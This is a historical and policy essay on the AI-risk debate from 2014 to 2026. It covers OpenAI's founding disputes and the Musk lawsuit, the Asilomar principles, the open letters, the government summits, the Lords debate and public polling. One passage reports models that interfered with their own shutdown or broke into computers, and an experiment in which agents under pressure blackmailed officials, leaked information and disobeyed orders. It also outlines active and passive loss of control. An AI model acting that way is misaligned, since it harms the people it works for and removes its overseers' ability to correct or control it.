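Whether openness would spread power depended on what was scarce. Bostrom gave a simple model in which building advanced AI takes three key ideas, and a person working alone has a 10% chance of finding each in time. That person has a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A team of ten such people has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, so it is 276 times as likely to succeed. If other researchers publish the first two ideas, the person alone has a 10% chance of success and the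 team has a 65% chance, so the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

Openness helps lone inventors when ideas are scarce, but if computing power is the scarce resource, published ideas are most useful to whoever owns the most computers. In 2016, Bostrom couldn't tell whether ideas or computing power would be scarce.

In 2017, OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* needed far more computing power than expected, and OpenAI, by its own account, realised that it would need billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever told Musk that general AI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, which was up to ten times what the funders had pledged. He also expected AI to prove a long-standing conjecture within three years, but this took about nine.

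### The founders and the lawsuit

The founders concluded that nobody would give a charity billions of dollars for computers, and that summer they discussed turning OpenAI into a company. They had to decide who would control it. As Brockman understood it, Musk wanted more than half of the shares. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly.

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that this plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for AI at or above human level. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, including one by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would allow Musk to become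 a dictator. In the same email they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to it.

The argument for OpenAI was that its founders would be safer owners of powerful AI than Google, but less than two years after the launch, they did not trust one another with such technology.

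In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned him that a laboratory too poor to compete might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk agreed but the others didn't, and Musk left the board in February. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit business. It also became more secretive, as Sutskever had said it should. That year it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without describing how the model was built, citing both competition and safety.

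OpenAI completed a larger reorganisation in October 2025. Its business is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), which the original non-profit still controls. Microsoft owns 27% of the business, a stake worth about $135 billion at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI says its mission hasn't changed.

Musk disagreed. In his 2024 lawsuit he accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. By then he had his own AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes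 his promise to appeal.

OpenAI's structure was originally supposed to be the reason people could trust it. But when Elon Musk, one of its main donors, sued, the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce the rules of a non-profit.

### Washington and Westminster in October 2016

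Governments mostly thought they had time. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council wrote the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 12 October 2016. It accepted industry experts' view that general AI was at least decades away, and said fears of superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

The committee argued that the right policies for the near future were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, pay for long-term research, and watch for signs that general AI was getting closer. Karnofsky could have agreed with much of this advice.

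But the two sets of policies differ in how much they rely on warning signs. Watching for milestones matters only if superintelligence is possible. In that case, the plan depends on officials noticing a milestone in time to act, and on the next government continuing to watch. In March 2017, when asked about AI taking American jobs, the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the problem was 50 to 100 years away and not on the administration's radar screen.

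In *Wired* that autumn, Barack Obama told Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, that he thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off. He had told his national security staff, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world," and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. But one of his examples was close to Russell's argument. He imagined a program whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles, and which taught itself to be very good at it.

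Ito said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. The joke relies on the same assumption as the White House report, that people will recognise the moment when it comes and still be able to act.

Obama wanted government to regulate a young technology lightly and pay for a lot of research. He worked out that spending the same share of the economy on AI as America had once spent on the space programme would mean $80 billion a year, and guessed that actual spending was below $1 billion.

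In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reached a similar conclusion the same month in *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. The committee thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but wanted careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once. Most of the report was about skills, jobs, and AI systems whose decisions are biased or can't be explained. Its main proposal was a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The government didn't create one, but in 2018 it set up an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

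Waiting was reasonable given what most AI researchers believed in 2016. The governments trusted experts to tell them when that changed, but the experts turned out to be poor at predicting it.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than a hundred researchers, executives and academics to Asilomar, where the AAAI's panel had dismissed most fears of an intelligence explosion eight years earlier. The organisers had condensed recommendations from recent reports on AI into a list. Participants commented on the list before they arrived, rewrote it in small groups, and voted on each item. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

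Many of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles deal with ordinary matters, such as privacy and sharing AI's economic benefits. Four address the questions that divided people most.

| Principle | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | What the standards are and who checks |
| Capability caution | "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" | When AI might reach any given level |
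| Importance | Advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and needs care and resources to match | How likely the change is |
| Recursive self-improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures" | Which measures, and who imposes them |

A 90% rule favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 500 years could support the principle on capability caution, because it concerns how capable AI might become, not how soon. Under another principle, efforts against catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who thinks the risk is close to zero commits to almost nothing by supporting it.

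Still, the list went further than the 2015 open letter by mentioning both superintelligence and existential risk. Thousands of people signed the list, including Hassabis, Sutskever and Yann LeCun. The participants were not a fair sample of the field, but many of them were building the technology.

The importance principle was probably the closest a large group of AI researchers came in these years to saying that AI could be the most important conversation of our time. It falls short of that claim because it doesn't compare AI with anything else.

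The principle on races was tested hardest. Hassabis and Sutskever both signed it, and a year later Musk told Sutskever that OpenAI would fail unless it took dramatic action to catch up with Google. None of the emails shows anyone cutting corners on safety, and Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But a promise to cooperate means little if the people who make it also believe that their rival's victory would be a disaster. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

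### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk spoke to US state governors at their summer meeting in Rhode Island. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and contrasted it with car crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people but not society as a whole. Governments usually regulate an industry after years of accidents and public anger, and Musk thought this would be too late for AI. He complained that people wouldn't react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

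His best argument was that a regulator had to slow every company at once, because a company that slowed down alone to be careful would have to answer to shareholders who could see its rivals pulling ahead. This addresses the problem Bostrom had described. If the law makes every developer do six months of safety work, a careful developer no longer loses its lead over rivals under the same law by doing that work.

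Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulator's first task would be to learn what was happening, and that rules would follow. This proposal was more modest than his language suggested. The White House had also recommended that government track AI's progress, but it didn't want a new agency with the power to act on the findings.

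Rodney Brooks put Ducey's objection more sharply in an interview with TechCrunch. He said a regulation either changes something in the world or it doesn't, and asked, "what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" It was a fair question in 2017, when no existing program could have threatened civilisation and nobody knew what a dangerous one would look like. The objection wouldn't have applied to an agency that only gathered information. In the *New York Times* that September, Oren Etzioni suggested that lawmakers regulate what AI systems do and leave research alone. He proposed, for example, requiring an AI to disclose that it isn't human.

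Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, objected to the warnings themselves. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical". When a viewer asked about Musk's views during a live video on 23 July 2017, Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios" and thought it was "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would soon diagnose diseases and prevent car accidents, so anyone who wanted to slow it down was arguing against those benefits.

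Zuckerberg was right that delay can kill people. Bostrom cites an estimate of 1.2 million deaths a year on the world's roads. If driverless cars could prevent 90% of them, a rule that delayed such cars by a year would lead to about 1.1 million deaths. But there were 7.5 billion people in 2017, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 7,000. Zuckerberg would have had to argue that early regulation couldn't reduce the risk even that much. He could have made a decent case, since nobody knew which rules would help. Musk was selling cars that partly drove themselves and hadn't asked for a halt to them.

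Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". The remark got far more attention than anything Musk had told the governors about shareholders, and in it he didn't address Zuckerberg's point about the harm of delay. Congress still had not set up a regulator for advanced AI when ChatGPT came out five years later.

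## How the debate since 2022 compares

By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022. The public debate about AI risk soon resumed and became more prominent than before. Most of the reasoning had already appeared in what Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell published in 2014. But some of the best-known participants were new, and they could point to existing systems and wanted much more than research grants.

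### From research to a ban

| Text | What the signatories asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | More research to make AI robust and beneficial | More than 8,000 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Equal priority with pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of experts and public figures |
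| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 71,000 |

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, also organised the pause letter. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The signatories quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be planned for with care and resources that match its importance, and complained that nobody was doing this. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Musk had registered an AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

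No leading company announced a pause in response to the letter. Six months later, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom" and that he hadn't expected the letter to stop them. Musk had described the same problem to the state governors in 2017.

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, the signatories wrote that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The 2015 letter did not use the word "extinction".

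The statement comes closer to the priority claim than any other text signed by so many leading AI researchers and executives, because it compares AI with other dangers, which the Asilomar principles didn't do. But it puts AI level with pandemics and nuclear war, not above them, and it gives no probability or remedy. That made it easy for people with different plans to sign. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed and went on building more powerful systems.

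The organisers of the AI extinction statement said they wanted to "open up discussion", because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Pranksters had added Yann LeCun's name to the earlier pause letter, but the organisers of the extinction statement confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

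In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which goes much further and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists have reached a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It has since collected 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't sign this one.

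The two conditions reverse the burden of proof. In 2015 researchers asked for money to find out whether advanced AI could be made safe, while companies kept developing AI. Under the 2025 text, companies could not build superintelligence until the research had succeeded and the public had agreed. The text leaves open what counts as superintelligence and as consensus, so somebody would still have to decide.

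### The people who give the warning

In 2014 critics could fairly complain that the most famous people warning about AI didn't build it, but that complaint has been hard to defend since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, became equally outspoken.

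Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun, then at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". The three men know the technology about equally well, so readers who want to defer to experts have to choose between them. Knowing how to train neural networks also doesn't make someone good at forecasting what society will do with them.

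Many of the other participants had also been part of the earlier debate. Russell and Tegmark had continued to speak about AI risk throughout. Bill Gates signed the 2023 statement. Hassabis had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Amodei had reviewed applications for Musk's grants and helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The later debate was therefore partly among the same people, now in more senior jobs, and their agreement is no more independent than it was in 2014.

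### From paperclips to working systems

Bostrom's paperclip machine was imaginary, but by 2026 advocates could cite models that had interfered with their own shutdown and others that had broken into real organisations' computers. They could also cite experiments such as one described in a House of Lords Library briefing, in which researchers gave AI agents harmless business goals in an invented company. Under pressure, some agents blackmailed officials, leaked information and disobeyed orders. Because the setting was artificial, the experiment shows that such systems can do these things, but not how often they would in a real office.

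This evidence strongly supports the claim that machines can do difficult intellectual work, and gives fairly good support to the claim that a system will pursue a task in ways its makers didn't want. The last step of the argument, in which people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, still rests on reasoning much like that of 2014. The Library reported in January 2026 that experts agreed existing systems couldn't undermine human control, but disagreed about whether later ones ever would.

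The Library's briefing also distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, a system works to escape oversight, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. In the passive kind, people stop supervising a system because its decisions are too fast or opaque to check, because they trust it too much, or because competitors have already handed the same work to machines. Passive loss of control doesn't require an intelligence explosion. It resembles, on a larger scale, the Wisconsin case that ProPublica reported in 2016, in which a judge relied on a COMPAS score.

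The central point, that AI could cause harm without malice, stayed the same. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. Russell had argued much the same on Edge almost eleven years earlier.

### Company interests, China and present harms

One objection that became much more common after 2022 is that the warnings serve AI companies. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download. Altman had asked the US Senate that May for an agency to license powerful models. A giant company can easily afford a licence, but the cost might put a small rival out of business. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis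 and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying".

In 2015 critics said that advocates were protecting their salaries at small institutes. Far more money is at stake now, so people have better reason to be suspicious. But a financial motive doesn't fit everyone. Hinton gave up a job at Google, Bengio works at a university, and Altman stated his view when he had no AI company to protect. OpenAI also opposed a law on catastrophic risks that California considered in 2024, though it might have been expected to support one if, as Ng argued, AI companies wanted rules to hold back smaller rivals. A better explanation may be that executives find it easier to favour regulation in general than any particular regulation.

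The other objection, that a country that slows down will lose to China, has roots in the earlier period. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. But hardly anyone in 2017 was asking companies to stop. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, as well as interviews with AI professionals. It identifies the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up as one of the main disputes about the technology.

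The argument for hurrying to beat China depends on how bad finishing second would be compared with causing a disaster. In an invented example, hurrying raises a country's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 15% and lowers its chance of finishing second from 50% to 10%. The second change is four times as large as the first, so hurrying is worthwhile only if finishing second is at least a quarter as bad as the disaster. Somebody who pictures the disaster as a bad accident will want to hurry, but somebody who pictures human extinction won't, because losing a race to China is hardly a quarter as bad as that. People who invoke China therefore still have to judge how dangerous superintelligence is, and they have usually assumed that whoever builds it first will be able to control it.

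The dispute over present harms continued almost unchanged. Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of language models, replied that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from companies' choices. Kate Crawford had made a similar argument in 2016. The pause letter did, however, also mention propaganda and lost jobs. The argument went on even after later experiments found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

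### The summits

In 2016 governments wrote reports about advanced AI. In November 2023 Britain invited governments and companies to discuss it at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good and Alan Turing had broken codes. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration committed its signatories to very little beyond understanding the risks better.

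Governments reaffirmed their commitment to safety in Seoul in May 2024, but the final text of the Paris meeting in February 2025 dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability. Neither Britain nor the United States signed it. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The names of the meetings also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026.

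One lasting result of Bletchley was Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by January 2026. The 2016 White House report had recommended that officials watch for signs that general AI was getting closer, and some now do so full-time, though they have no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### The House of Lords, January 2026

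On 8 January 2026, thirteen members of the House of Lords, including a government minister, spent 52 minutes debating whether advanced AI would stay controllable. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Hansard (2026), the official record. He cited the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction should be "a global priority" and turned it into the priority claim by saying that in his opinion it should be "the global priority".

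People also still repeated others' warnings in stronger terms than the originals. Fairfax told the Lords that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei had given that range in 2023 for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which needn't mean destroying humanity. Fairfax also recommended the film *Ex Machina*. Some of the agreement among the speakers came from one organisation, ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Fairfax thanked it for helping with his speech, and another speaker thanked it for its briefings.

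Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, retold the comparison with an alien civilisation from the 2014 newspaper article and credited it to Russell. In his version, people answer the aliens with an out-of-office message. Other members used the debate, which was about losing control of AI, to raise more immediate problems. Baroness Foster talked about talking toys and young people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Baroness Kidron feared that Britain would come to depend on American systems it could not inspect or abandon. Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would ever reach human level and worried about what happens to services that rely on AI when the power fails.

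Baroness Harding made the most original proposal, a new version of the Warnock committee. In 1984, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only a couple of days, that committee recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research. The rule has lasted forty years. It worked partly because it came early, which is a good argument against the House of Commons committee's view in 2016 that it was too soon to regulate AI. But a 14-day limit is easy to check, and nobody has found an equally simple limit for a machine's intelligence.

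Lord Leong replied for the government that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that a single law would probably miss something. He promised up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, and mentioned support of about £500 million for British AI start-ups. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but the government hadn't published a bill by the time of the debate.

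### Washington, Beijing and Anthropic

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026) objected that the bill would cover systems that already exist. In 2017, Rodney Brooks had asked Musk which behaviour he wanted a regulation to change. Sanders and Casar have an answer, but legislators have to define the precursors narrowly enough to exclude ordinary software and broadly enough to cover a dangerous system before it is finished. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI,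 was a priority for the next Congress.

The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Its publication in the party's main journal counts against the argument that the United States can't slow down because Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously, although an essay isn't a policy and China still wants to lead in AI.

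Amodei (30 November 2026) announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

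Six weeks is about a quarter of what the pause letter asked of every laboratory in 2023, and only one company is doing it. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The announcement still shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily. It also supports Musk's 2017 point that a regulator would have to slow everyone at once to make much difference.

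### What the public thinks

Public opinion then and now is hard to compare because pollsters have rarely repeated the same questions about AI over many years, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. Monmouth University did, polling 1,005 Americans in spring 2015 and 805 in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared (Monmouth University Poll, 2015 and 2023).

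| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about this | 16% | 25% |
| Thought AI would do more good than harm | 11% | 9% |
| Thought AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |

The 11-point rise in existential worry is too large to be chance. It came before both of the 2023 texts, so their signatories didn't cause it. Greater awareness of AI doesn't easily explain it either, since in both years people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard nothing. Most of the increase was among people over 35. The most surprising findings are how worried Americans already were in 2015, when few of them followed the subject, and how little their general opinion of AI changed in eight years.

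Public concern has fluctuated since 2023. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). Opinion has since begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

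Other recent polls give higher numbers. Common Dreams reported one in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In December 2025, 75% of Britons gave YouGov a similar answer. The gap between these figures and Monmouth's 44% doesn't establish that worry has soared, because the questions differ. A person can be "concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

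Questions about likelihood produce much lower figures. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s* reports that in December 2014, just after Stephen Hawking's BBC interview, 27% of Americans thought full AI probably would end humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. The two polls used different wording and sampled different groups, so the match is partly luck, but it doesn't support the idea that the public has come to expect a catastrophe.

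Polls that make people choose among threats come closest to testing the priority claim. YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 5% chose AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. AI was the only threat chosen more often in 2023 than the year before, but that year 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and 29% pandemics. When Americans were asked much the same question in August 2025, 16% chose AI and 22% an asteroid, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

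People do want governments and companies to be careful with AI. The share of Britons who wanted a realistic government plan for threats from AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 64% in 2023. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. When asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. More of Quinnipiac's respondents feared what people would do with AI (52%) than what autonomous AI agents would do (33%). That is closer to Barack Obama's view in 2016 than to Bostrom's.

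But in Jain's poll only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Of the 27% who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, only about one in fourteen listed it, hardly more than among voters as a whole. The rest, 25% of all voters, may not care, as Jain's title suggests, or they may think that the danger is far off or that no politician can do anything about it. Most AI researchers had the same doubts about urgency and tractability in 2016.
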